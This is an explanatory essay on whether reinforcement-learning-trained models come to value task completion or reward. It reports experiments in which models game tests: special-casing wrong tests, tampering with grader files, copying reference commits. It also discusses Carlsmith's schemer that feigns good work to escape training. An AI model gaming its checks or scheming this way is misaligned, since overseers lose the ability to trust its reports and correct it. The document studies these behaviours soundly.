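# Task completion as a terminal goal in models trained by reinforcement learning

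## Valuing the task and valuing the score

In reinforcement learning, developers give an AI model tasks, score each result with a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models into agents that write code, run it and fix what breaks. The resulting agent may care about the reward itself, or it may care about getting the task done, with the reward as a by-product. Both goals call for the same work as long as the grading is right, so a developer who looks only at scores cannot tell which one the agent has.

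A goal is terminal when an agent values it for its own sake. The hypothesis is that a model values completing its assigned task in this way. Writing on AI risk has focused more on models that value the score they receive in training. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that the field often treats reward-seeking models as a central case of AI with the wrong goals.

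### How a reward changes a policy

Seen from outside, a trained model is a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the model observes. For a coding agent, the observations are the instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its commands so far, and the actions are the text and commands it produces next. The grader is whatever turns an attempt into a reward. It may be a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should), a reward model (a second AI model that predicts how a person would rate the answer) or a human rater.

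An episode is the stretch of activity over which the training process computes one reward and uses it to update the policy. Redwood Research points out that the standard practice with language models is to give a single reward at the end, so all the actions in the episode share it. An episode need not match a whole transcript. If developers train an agent to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the checking is a separate episode.

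Training repeats three steps. Take an agent that has to repair a function for sorting dates. It makes an attempt: it reads the file, edits some lines, runs the code and stops. The grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Then comes the update. For each action in the attempt, the software works out how to nudge the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its behavior, so that this action becomes a little more probable in that situation. It multiplies the nudge by the reward. In symbols, the simplest version is

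Δθ = α · R · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, πθ(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy picks action aₜ after observing sₜ, R for the episode's reward and α for a small step size. An attempt that earned 1 becomes more likely, and one that earned 0 leaves the weights where they were. Practical algorithms refine this, for instance by comparing each attempt with the average one, so that a failure makes its own actions less likely.

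R appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so the policy doesn't need to observe it, predict it or have any concept of it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concluded that in this family of methods reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whatever they are about. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's processing at those moments mostly concerns trash and cans, so each press strengthens routines for spotting trash and carrying it to the can. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but this gives it no reason to grab the button, because no press ever strengthened a habit of acting for the button's sake. One objection is that the robot could have thought early on that putting trash away brings reward, and had that thought strengthened. Turner replies that if the room had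 blue walls, the robot might just as well have thought that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and nobody expects training to produce a robot that values blue walls.

The expectation that a model will value the score comes partly from textbooks, which describe the learner as maximizing reward. Some theorems show that it does, but they assume, roughly, that the learner tries everything. A learner that met their conditions would have to cross the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. Real training explores only a small part of what a policy could do and strengthens only the behavior it finds there.

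None of this rules out a model that wants reward. If thoughts about reward do precede a rewarded action, the update strengthens them as it would any others. The 2022 essay's argument applied to systems that learn what reward is only after they have acquired other habits. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) drops this argument from timing because a language model already knows what reward is, and what optimizing it would mean, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that mainly pursues reward, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in just 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the researchers had been nudging it to do so. This is good evidence about tampering, which is a drastic act, but much weaker evidence about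 a model that leaves the grader alone and does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The follow-up acknowledges that nobody then had experimental data on this quieter behavior.

### The choice test

Turner's 2022 essay also suggests what it would mean for an agent to want the reward. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. In the essay's example, the agent can have either the reward and no pizza or the pizza and no reward.

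Suppose the agent with the date function knows that, because of faults in the grader, it will receive a pass if it leaves the function broken and a failure if it repairs the function properly. A task-completer repairs the function, since its terminal goal is a finished task. A reward-seeker leaves it broken to get the pass, since its terminal goal is a high reward on the current episode.

When the grader gives reward exactly when the agent has completed the task, a policy never has to choose between completing the task and getting a high score, so training cannot distinguish policies that value the task from policies that value the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for a model that pursues what its developers intend, which acts just like a reward-seeker whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.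 The paper addresses this by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match.

The test shows only what an agent picks, not why. An agent that wants reward only as a means, say to protect some other goal from further training, would take the recorded pass as readily as an agent that wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues accept this in their definition, which covers both. Picking the repair is also ambiguous, because an agent that wanted to please the user or cared about honest work would repair the function too.

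### Carlsmith's widget engineers

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) classifies models by what their efforts aim at. He illustrates the classes with engineers at a widget company who all get good performance reviews but work for different reasons.

One engineer just wants to build good widgets of the type the firm wants, and gets good reviews because the widgets are good. Carlsmith calls the corresponding model a training saint. It pursues the "specified goal", roughly what the reward process rewards, including in situations that never came up in training, provided the process stays the same.

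A colleague who wants the good review builds the same widgets for now, but would build something else if the reviewers' taste changed. The matching model is a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", which is the reward-seeker in the choice test. Carlsmith adds that a reward process has several parts, such as the sensor readings that record what happened, the evaluation of those readings and the number stored in a database. Models that pursue different parts might behave very differently once the parts no longer match.

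Another engineer is trying to make a somewhat different widget from the one the firm ordered, and gets good reviews because the designs are close enough. Carlsmith calls a model like this a misgeneralized non-training-gamer. It pursues a proxy goal, which differs from the rewarded goal but was correlated with it in training.

The schemer seeks high reward now in order to gain power later. It expects that scoring well will keep its goals intact or lead to more influence for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith compares it to a worker whose employer has connected the worker's brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it toward better widget engineering. The worker would rather compose music, but makes the best widgets possible in the hope that the machine will leave those musical ambitions alone until there is a chance to escape. Carlsmith put the probability of something like this at about 25 percent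 for a goal-directed model that is produced by standard training methods and understands that it is in training.

The task-completer is close to the training saint. Both may understand the grader fully, and neither aims at it, but their goals come from different sources. Carlsmith defines the saint's specified goal by what the reward process would reward, and grants that the line between the process and the thing it rewards quickly blurs. Suppose the tests for the date function would accept a program that merely lists the expected answers. Then the specified goal could equally be "make these tests pass" or "sort dates correctly", and a saint with the first goal would write the list. A task-completer takes its goal from the assignment, so this difference disappears when the grading is accurate. The assignment also changes from one episode to the next, so a task-completer's goal is to do whatever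 the current instructions specify, whereas Carlsmith's usual example of a saint, a model that collects gold coins, always has the same goal.

Carlsmith is inclined to expect goals somewhere near reward. Such goals lead to well-rewarded behavior, and developers can find and penalize goals that separate easily from reward, such as curiosity, by building situations in which following them scores badly. That argument has little force against task completion, because when the grading is good, developers cannot build a situation in which finishing the task scores badly.

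### What it means to ascribe a motivation

Words like "wants" and "cares" need careful definition when applied to a neural network. Redwood Research builds on what it calls the behavioral selection model, a method for predicting an AI's motivations by identifying which ones would lead to the behavior that training strengthens. In that framework, a motivation is a summary of which outcomes a policy's choices favor. Calling a policy a task-completer means that, across a wide range of situations, it tends to choose the actions it expects will finish the task. This can be true even if no component of the network stores a goal and the network does not search through possible plans. Turner's definition similarly allows an agent to count as a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward. Højmark and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a policy seeks reward only to the extent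 that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its actions.

The behavioral reading would be empty if taken too loosely, because any behavior favors the outcomes it produces. By that standard, a policy that always closes a bracket after opening one is motivated to close brackets. Ascribing a goal becomes useful when it helps predict choices in situations unlike those already seen. An agent that values the task should look for another route when the usual one fails and should not be satisfied by a pass it knows to be false, whereas an agent that values reward should stop at the false pass. It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do with no visible grader. Redwood Research thinks it could well carry on as though it were still in training, in which case even its behavior outside training would not readily reveal that it seeks reward.

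A model's own words don't settle the matter either. Turner notes in the follow-up that when a model's written reasoning mentions getting a higher reward, this may be a loose way of talking about doing well as much as a sign of the model's ultimate goal. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people who saw how OpenAI's model o3 reasoned late in its reinforcement learning took it for a plain reward-seeker, but a researcher who had studied that reasoning thought the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is".

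Real models probably mix motives. Carlsmith expects this, and Redwood Research describes its own types as idealizations with blurry borders. The mixture may also shift with the setting. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that is guided by what satisfies users in ordinary chat but reasons about graders on agentic tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. It is also unclear how firmly current models pursue any goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested did not fully use their abilities toward a goal they had been given. At the extreme, a model could have a kludge of motivations, many narrow drives that together produce well-rewarded behavior with no single goal behind them. "Task-completer" is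 best understood as a matter of degree, depending on how much of a model's behavior in a given setting the task goal explains.

Wanting to finish the assigned task is also different from wanting whatever the developer intends. A developer who asks an agent to get a program running usually wants the agent to leave other people's files alone too, but a task-completer cares about this only as far as it is part of the task.

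How plausible a task goal is depends first on whether accurate grading really makes pursuing the task earn as much reward as pursuing reward itself, and over which attempts. Commenting on Turner's 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that once a model understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, so training will come to favor the pursuit of reward. Christiano argued that a task goal could persist only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that reward and completion may go together closely enough in an agent's early experience for it to end up wanting either or both, and that other features of the training algorithm can favor a policy that earns slightly less reward.

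What "the task" refers to is a separate question. One reader of Turner's follow-up wrote that models like o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", but that this task is closer to reward than to human intention, since various ways of tampering with the testing code count as solving it. An agent could pass the choice test on its own understanding of the assignment but fail it on the developer's. What a model has learned to count as finishing a coding exercise also has to carry over somehow to work that looks nothing like one. The same reader doubted that o3's wish to solve the task extends much beyond certain kinds of coding.

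## Why a coding agent with accurate tests earns the same reward under either goal

The standard example for the behavioral selection model is a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose at first that the tests check everything the task asks for, and that the reward model gives full marks to finished work and none to anything else. For simplicity, a full score counts as a reward of 1 and anything less as 0.

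### Equal rewards under accurate grading

Let C be 1 if an attempt really completes the task and 0 if it does not, and let R be the reward. An attempt τ is everything the agent does from reading the instructions to stopping, and π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces that attempt. The policy's expected reward is

E[R] = Σ_τ π(τ) · R(τ)

Accurate grading means that R(τ) = C(τ) for every attempt the policy can produce. Replacing R with C gives

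E[R] = Σ_τ π(τ) · C(τ) = P(C = 1)

so the expected reward is simply the probability of completing the task. A reward-seeker tries to make the left side large and a task-completer tries to make the right side large, but the two sides are the same number. If both agents are able enough to finish 70 tasks out of 100, both earn 70.

The training update after each attempt doesn't distinguish a task-completer from a reward-seeker either, because it depends only on the reward and on what the agent observed and did. It strengthens whatever computation led to the reward, whether that computation was aimed at writing a working function or at passing the tests. Accurate grading therefore reinforces whichever goal the agent already has. If a model has some of both goals, they lead to the same edits, and passing the tests reinforces both.

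*Reward is not the optimization target* makes the point more generally. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This argument removes one reason to expect a reward-seeker, but it gives no reason to expect a task-completer over an agent that seeks red objects.

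### What the two agents have to share

The result applies to agents that are equally skilled, work equally hard and agree with the grader about what counts as finished. Equal skill matters because a reward-seeker that knows a lot about graders but little about dates will fail at sorting dates, and its knowledge of graders won't help it pass accurate tests.

The two goals can earn different rewards if developers subtract a little reward for every extra minute of work. A reward-seeker stops checking its work once another check would probably lose more reward than it gains. A task-completer that ignores the penalty keeps checking, finishes slightly more tasks and may earn slightly less. A time limit can instead put the reward-seeker at a disadvantage, if it spends part of its time working out what the grader will reward.

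Partial credit has a similar effect. Say the date function has ten tests, each worth a point. The agent can submit a patch that is sure to pass eight, or rewrite the function with a 60 percent chance of passing all ten and a 40 percent chance of passing none. The patch earns 8 points and the rewrite averages 6, so a reward-seeker submits the patch. An agent that cares only about finishing the function prefers the rewrite, since the patch can't finish it. The two goals coincide only if the task-focused agent values partial progress in the same proportion as the grader.

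The agent's idea of "done" also has to match what the tests check. An agent that considers the function finished once it sorts valid dates will lose reward if the tests include malformed ones, and training will push its idea of the task toward what the tests check. Even when the two match, the agent and its developers may disagree about which methods are acceptable. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents in training searched the project's version history for the commit that held the reference solution. The developers counted this as reward hacking because the agents had skipped the problem-solving. But the reference code works, so an agent that wanted only a working program could have done the same.

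### Errors the agent cannot steer

Christiano's condition, that reward must match completion perfectly, is stricter than the derivation needs. The grader may make mistakes as long as the agent has no way to influence them. Let f be the chance that the grader passes wrong work and m the chance that it fails right work, and suppose that neither chance depends on anything else about the attempt. Then

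E[R] = f + (1 − f − m) · P(C = 1)

With f = 0.1, m = 0.2 and a 70 percent success rate, either agent earns 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.59 per task. Both agents' rewards have fallen, but they still earn more by completing more tasks.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in the training of language models and found that models often tolerate many such errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5 to 72 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, for idealized random errors, learning goes backward once f and m add up to more than 1.

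Errors that the agent can trigger are much more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6 percent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean grader. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) traces the harm from such triggers mainly to how often the model produces the triggering behavior at the start of training and how well that behavior fits with correct answers.

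Real coding tests have errors of this kind. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For 28.5 percent of those tasks, a program that kept revising its attacks found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Tests can also reject correct work. When language models wrote the tests for bug repairs, 61.9 percent of those tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. Reward models also have loopholes, and some AI judges approve a response that consists of a single colon.

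### A hundred tasks with flawed tests

Suppose a developer trains the coding agent on 100 tasks. The tests are accurate on 85 of them. On 10, the tests have a loophole that lets a certain kind of incorrect work pass, and on the last 5, they reject correct work and accept something incorrect. Honest attempts produce correct work 70 percent of the time on all three kinds of task. The task-completer always works honestly, while the reward-seeker recognizes every flaw in the tests and exploits it.

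| Tasks | Reward of the task-completer | Reward of the reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 85 with accurate tests | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 10 with a loophole | 7 | 10 |
| 5 that reject right work | 0 | 5 |
| All 100 | 66.5 | 74.5 |

The reward-seeker earns 8 more points but completes fewer tasks. The task-completer completes 70 tasks, including an average of 3.5 for which it gets no credit. The reward-seeker completes 59.5 if it uses the loopholes without first attempting those tasks.

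Most of the 8-point gap comes from the 5 tasks whose tests reject correct work. The 10 tasks with loopholes add only 3 points, because honest work already passes 7 of them. The gap is 10 × (1 − p) + 5, where p is the honest success rate. As p rises, loopholes add less to the gap, but the overly strict tests still add 5 points. The gap is wider on hard tasks. If p is 20 percent, the task-completer earns 19 points and the reward-seeker earns 32.

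These figures assume a reward-seeker that never mistakes a sound test for a flawed one. If it tries to cheat on an accurate test, it loses the 70 percent chance of reward that honest work would have given it. Its lead would disappear if it did this on about 13 percent of the 85 sound tasks (8 divided by 59.5). A weak model that guesses badly about its tests may therefore earn more by doing the work. Christiano's argument concerns systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world, which matters here because the extra reward goes to agents that can tell which graders are broken.

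### How group comparison magnifies a rare hack

Averages over 100 tasks leave out how strongly a single lucky hack can affect training. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The update multiplies each attempt's nudge by its advantage instead of by the raw reward:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

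Suppose a task is so hard that honest work always fails, but one of 8 attempts passes by a hack. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the hack's advantage is 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65. The other seven attempts each have an advantage of about −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward the hack and mildly away from the other attempts, including honest work that nearly succeeded.

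If all 8 attempts had failed, every reward would have equaled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. On very hard tasks, then, hacks may be the only attempts the model learns from. Even if only 1 attempt in 100 contains a hack, about 8 percent of groups will include at least one.

The push toward hacking is much weaker where honest work succeeds. If 7 attempts pass and one of those is a hack, the hack's advantage is only 0.38, the same as for each honest pass. Tasks that the model can solve honestly therefore protect it to some extent from learning to hack. Gupta and Joshi report a matching pattern in experiments where the model could tamper with its own grader. The model's early attempts at tampering failed and it went back to honest work, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking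 in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the programming problems.

The Dr. GRPO variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the lone hack's advantage from 2.65 to 0.875. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all attempts passed or all failed. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) looks at how such a filter may stop working once developers add other scores to the pass-or-fail score, as in the coding agent's reward. Suppose all 8 attempts fail the tests, but the reward model gives seven of them 0.50 and the eighth 0.51 for slightly nicer wording. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference, so the eighth attempt also gets an advantage of about 2.65.

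Whether hacks take over depends on more than their reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a grader that accepts all correct work and some wrong work, and call any accepted wrong response a hack, deliberate or not. The training objective is the total probability of acceptance, so it doesn't distinguish the two. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the model's weights would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. In their idealized version of training, that share grows exactly when

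(h − g) · (g − n) + q · ‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is a side effect of learning to produce correct work instead of rejected work. It is positive if this learning promotes hacks even more than correct work, and negative if it moves the model away from hacks. The second term is never negative and, other things equal, grows with q. While hacks are rare, the side effect determines the outcome, so a model that keeps learning from honest successes can become less inclined to hack. As the hacked share rises, the reward from hacks increasingly reinforces hacking. The balance can shift during training because all these quantities change with the model.

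### The dispute over small deviations

Christiano and Byrnes argued about flaws like these in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found it plausible that an agent would learn the task goal if reward tracked completion almost perfectly, except where the agent seizes control of the reward altogether. Finnveden found this less plausible if small deviations were always present. For instance, an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will like most.

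The coding agent's reward has both patterns. Its tests are exact on most tasks and badly wrong on a few. Its reward model probably gives slightly higher scores for pleasing presentation on nearly all tasks, so the reward model fits Finnveden's worry more closely than the tests do. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained with a grader that scored individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased a trained model's responses, 43 percent of its gain in reward vanished, so a large part of what it had learned was how to word its responses.

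Byrnes suggested that an agent that came to want completed tasks early on might later avoid situations where reward doesn't match task completion, in order to keep its present goal, much as a person avoids addictive drugs. Turner gave a similar example of an agent that has learned to like raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it wants, it can stay out of the maze, and training never reinforces blueberry-seeking. A commenter called jacob_cannell objected that an agent able to foresee this change should also foresee the larger reward and go and get it. That objection depends on the agent planning by predicted reward, which is part of what is disputed.

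Deliberate avoidance also faces a more practical difficulty. Byrnes later explained that the comment was mostly about agents that plan with a model of the world and keep learning as they act. When updates come at the end of each episode, as they usually do for language models, an agent that wants to preserve its goal may have the opposite incentive, to score as highly as it can so that training leaves its goal unchanged. Language models also sample their actions at random, so avoidance has to be nearly perfect. A hack that appears once in 10,000 attempts will still appear about 100 times in a million attempts.

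Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration can leave an agent with a goal other than reward, even if it avoids nothing on purpose, because training stops before reaching the best possible policy. The experiments give this some support. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which only 2 of 8 models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that errors in an ordinary set of coding tests raised the reward during training, but the share of wrong work that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems stayed about the same. These models evidently never learned to use the flaws available to them. That is encouraging about short training runs on small models, which make up most of the evidence.

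A head start alone is unlikely to preserve a task goal through a long training run. Suppose each round of training multiplies each goal's influence by e raised to its average reward. On the 100 tasks, the average reward was 0.665 for the task goal and 0.745 for the other goal. At those rates, a task goal that starts out a thousand times as influential loses its lead after about 86 rounds. Real training is much messier, but if the agent keeps encountering the flaws and sometimes exploits them, a constant difference in reward eventually outweighs the head start.

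Regularization, the other part of Byrnes's reply, has a more lasting effect because it acts throughout training. The term covers any pressure, apart from reward, that favors some policies over others. One common form penalizes the model for drifting from its starting behavior. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives each response its starting probability times e^(R/β), where R is the response's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, honest work always fails and the starting model hacks once in 10,000 attempts. With β at 0.2, hacks level off at about 1.5 percent of attempts however long training continues. With β at 0.1, they reach about 69 percent.

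A penalty on drift from the starting model can keep a model that rarely hacks from hacking much more. But the penalty contains no information about which accepted responses are correct, and Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the policy and the grader's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct work. They could reverse the trend toward hacking in a language model only by adding audits that revealed whether some accepted answers were right. The penalty also acts on behavior, so it doesn't show whether the model holds back because it wants the task done.

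If an agent is trained heavily and can find flaws in the training, it will probably come to exploit them unless regularization is strong. Christiano's side therefore has the better case about behavior. Its case about goals is weaker, because an agent can exploit a flaw without wanting reward in general.

### How fit the intended motive is

In the behavioral selection model, a motive is fitter the more the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. The motives that developers intend are usually not the fittest by this measure. An agent that wants to pass only the sound tests gives up the reward for passing the faulty ones and for scoring well with the reward model. In the 100-task example, an agent with the intended motive earns 66.5 out of a possible 74.5, about 11 percent below the maximum. This shortfall makes the intended motive less likely to be found after training but doesn't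 rule it out, because the model's earlier habits also matter and training never selects perfectly.

Reward-seeking is one of several ways to reach 74.5. A schemer that wants to protect some distant goal would exploit the same 15 tasks, and so would a kludge that combines honest work with a separate habit for each known flaw. A task-completer could also pick up a few such habits while keeping its general goal for everything else. Redwood Research suggests that training may favor a single goal that applies everywhere, because it gets reinforced in more situations. This is a reason to expect reward-seeking rather than a collection of habits, but a much weaker reason to expect it rather than the goal of following the current instructions, which is just as general.

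After reinforcement learning, companies also select models by testing them before release, and a model that earned 74.5 by cheating may fail a check that wasn't part of training. The honest agent could therefore be more likely to be selected overall. But Redwood Research warns that repeatedly removing models that visibly seek reward may leave ones that care about being deployed and will give up reward to look good.

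Developers can narrow the gap by repairing the graders. In one project that Gupta and Joshi describe, stricter grading cut agents' rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering their task completion rate. Developers can also change the instructions. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, which Redwood Research expects to bring aligned motives close to maximal fitness. If the instructions on the 15 flawed tasks are to pass the tests by any means, a task-completer can exploit every flaw as part of its assignment and earn the full 74.5. Repairing the graders does less than the equal-reward result might suggest, because a model can learn to hack even when trained only on correct solutions.

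## Reward hacking learned from correct solutions only

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only on solutions that contained no hacks. The model hacked more often after this training than before it on new problems from the same collection.

Each problem was a short programming exercise with test cases, one of which was wrong. One exercise asked for the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A function that otherwise works can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case. The researchers counted every such special case as a hack.

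The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning and a solution under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. In it, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. With this prompt, the model hacked 28 percent of the time.

The researchers next removed the hacks. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used another language model as a judge to look for special cases, and then checked the results by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, including the reasoning but not the system prompt, so the model learned to respond to the problem alone as it had when told to pass the tests at any cost. They call this re-contextualization.

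As a control, they trained another copy of the model on its honest solutions with the system prompt left in place. That copy hacked less than the original model, whereas the copy trained without the prompt hacked significantly more than the original.

The researchers also trained a model on hacks alone, with the prompt kept. It hacked only slightly more than the model trained on honest examples with the prompt deleted. One commenter called this comparison misleading, because a model that always sees the prompt in training may just learn to special-case when told to. The objection doesn't affect the main result, which compares the model with itself before training.

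Hacks that slipped through the filter probably don't explain the effect. Azarbal and colleagues first saw it in a multiple-choice version of the experiment, where the model reasoned about a problem and then picked one of two programs. Only one program had a special case, so nobody had to judge which answers were hacks.

### Why honest answers taught hacking

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the reasoning in the training examples. In half of the examples the model mentioned a test case, in 32 percent it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20 percent it noticed that a test was wrong. On the exercise about the smallest integer, it considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, decided to write the correct logic first, and never added the condition. Training on that example makes all of its text more likely, including the idea of getting around the test.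 On the next problem the model may have the same idea and act on it.

Training on honest examples can raise or lower the rate of hacking, as a rough calculation shows. Let t be the share of problems on which a model considers special-casing, and c the share of those on which it then special-cases. The hacking rate is t × c. Suppose training on the filtered examples raises t from 10 to 40 percent and lowers c from 50 to 25 percent, because the model always ends up honest in them. Hacking then doubles, from 5 to 10 percent. If a model already considers special-casing on 90 percent of problems, t can hardly rise, so the same fall in c would cut hacking from 45 to about 22 percent.

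These numbers are invented, but results from other models fit the pattern. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions with the prompt removed, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every case, hacking was higher than after training with the prompt left in.

This experiment also tested for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output through patterns a reader wouldn't notice. Such transfer works best between copies of the same model. The effect appeared in different models too, so subliminal learning can't fully explain it, though it may be why the effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini.

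Another commenter suspected that the filter favored problems that are hard to special-case. A model that discusses special-casing on such a problem but writes ordinary code is showing about as much inclination to hack as the problem allows. If the filter kept mostly these problems, the training set would be full of hacks the model considered but couldn't carry out. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias, because even if the model hacks a problem 80 percent of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one honest solution about 89 percent of the time.

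The most informative control, training on the code alone with the reasoning removed, is still missing. It would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed with commenters that it would be worth doing. The researchers judged ten randomly picked examples of the reasoning and found seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

### Credit assignment and the two goals

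Turner read the result as support for the view in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to a success. Credit assignment determines which earlier thoughts and decisions a reward strengthens. In the essay's example, a person goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys it. If the person was thinking about the friends and the nearby shop, the pleasure strengthens those thoughts. If the person was thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the pleasure strengthens that thought instead, and the person will more often do things because of the reward they expect.

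The coding agent from the earlier examples could fix its date function while thinking about how dates should sort, or while thinking about what the grader will accept. Accurate tests give both attempts the same reward. According to Turner, the first success makes the agent slightly more of a task-completer and the second makes it slightly more of a reward-seeker, so the agent's thoughts when it succeeds can determine which goal it learns when the reward does not.

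The 2025 experiment supports only part of this. In the thread *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a reader separates two claims. The first, which the experiment tests, is that the reasoning a model writes down affects how it behaves later. The second, which is closer to Turner's account, is that what caused the model to write that reasoning matters. Training favors the easiest way to make the same text more likely, which need not be the computation that first produced it.

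GPT-4o-mini wrote about passing the tests at least partly because a system prompt had told it to. With the prompt deleted, it had to learn to write the same text for some other reason. One of the published examples shows that the model can write a correct answer that doesn't follow from its stated plan. Asked for the largest of three integers, the model planned to return the first one in certain cases to satisfy a wrong test, but then wrote code that returns the true maximum.

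Oliver Daniels, another commenter, objected to Turner's claim of novelty because people had worried long before 2022 about models that score well for the wrong reasons. But that worry is usually about a motive that helps produce the high score, as a schemer's does, whereas a habit of considering special cases did not help GPT-4o-mini write honest code.

The researchers also did not measure the trained model's goal. A model that special-cases a wrong test may be pursuing reward, or it may treat passing the listed tests as part of its assignment. A more direct experiment would collect correct solutions under two prompts, one urging the model to earn reward and the other urging it to produce working code. The researchers would delete the prompts, train a separate copy of the model on each set of solutions, and then test whether each copy fakes a pass or fixes the code.

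### From filtered examples to reinforcement learning

Azarbal and colleagues say that their procedure is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own current attempts, including failures as well as successes, normally under the same prompt that produced them.

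The difference can be worked out for a simple policy that first picks a line of reasoning and then writes an answer. Let p be the probability of a given line of reasoning, s the success rate of the answers that follow it, and s̄ the policy's overall success rate. If each line of reasoning has its own adjustable weight θ and the grader is accurate, the average update is

E[Δθ] = α · p · (s − s̄)

where α is again the step size. Suppose the agent thinks about the grader in 20 percent of its attempts and about sorting dates in the rest, and succeeds 70 percent of the time either way. Each success strengthens the thought that came with it, but the two thoughts compete, and on average neither gains on the other. If thinking about the grader raised success to 80 percent, perhaps because it made the agent read the tests more carefully, that line of reasoning would spread. If it wasted time, it would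 die out.

Re-contextualized training makes the model more likely to produce thoughts that came from another prompt, whether or not they helped. Reinforcement learning with an accurate grader doesn't inherently do this, so the 2025 result probably overstates how readily such reinforcement learning would turn an honest model into a hacker. But reinforcement learning with an accurate grader also doesn't remove thoughts about the grader that don't hurt performance. The mix of thoughts a model brings to training therefore matters a lot, and OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about their graders without special prompting.

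Part of that mix comes from supervised training, which developers often use to prepare models for reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this stage with an arithmetic game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can solve the puzzle or edit the files that define and check it. The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had passed by tampering with the files.

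They then trained smaller models on this set, choosing ones that had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The models still almost never hacked after the warm-up, but several began to exploit the check within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking more than 96 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. In a separate run with three smaller models and the total fixed at 2,000 examples, hacking started earlier when a larger share of the examples were hacks.

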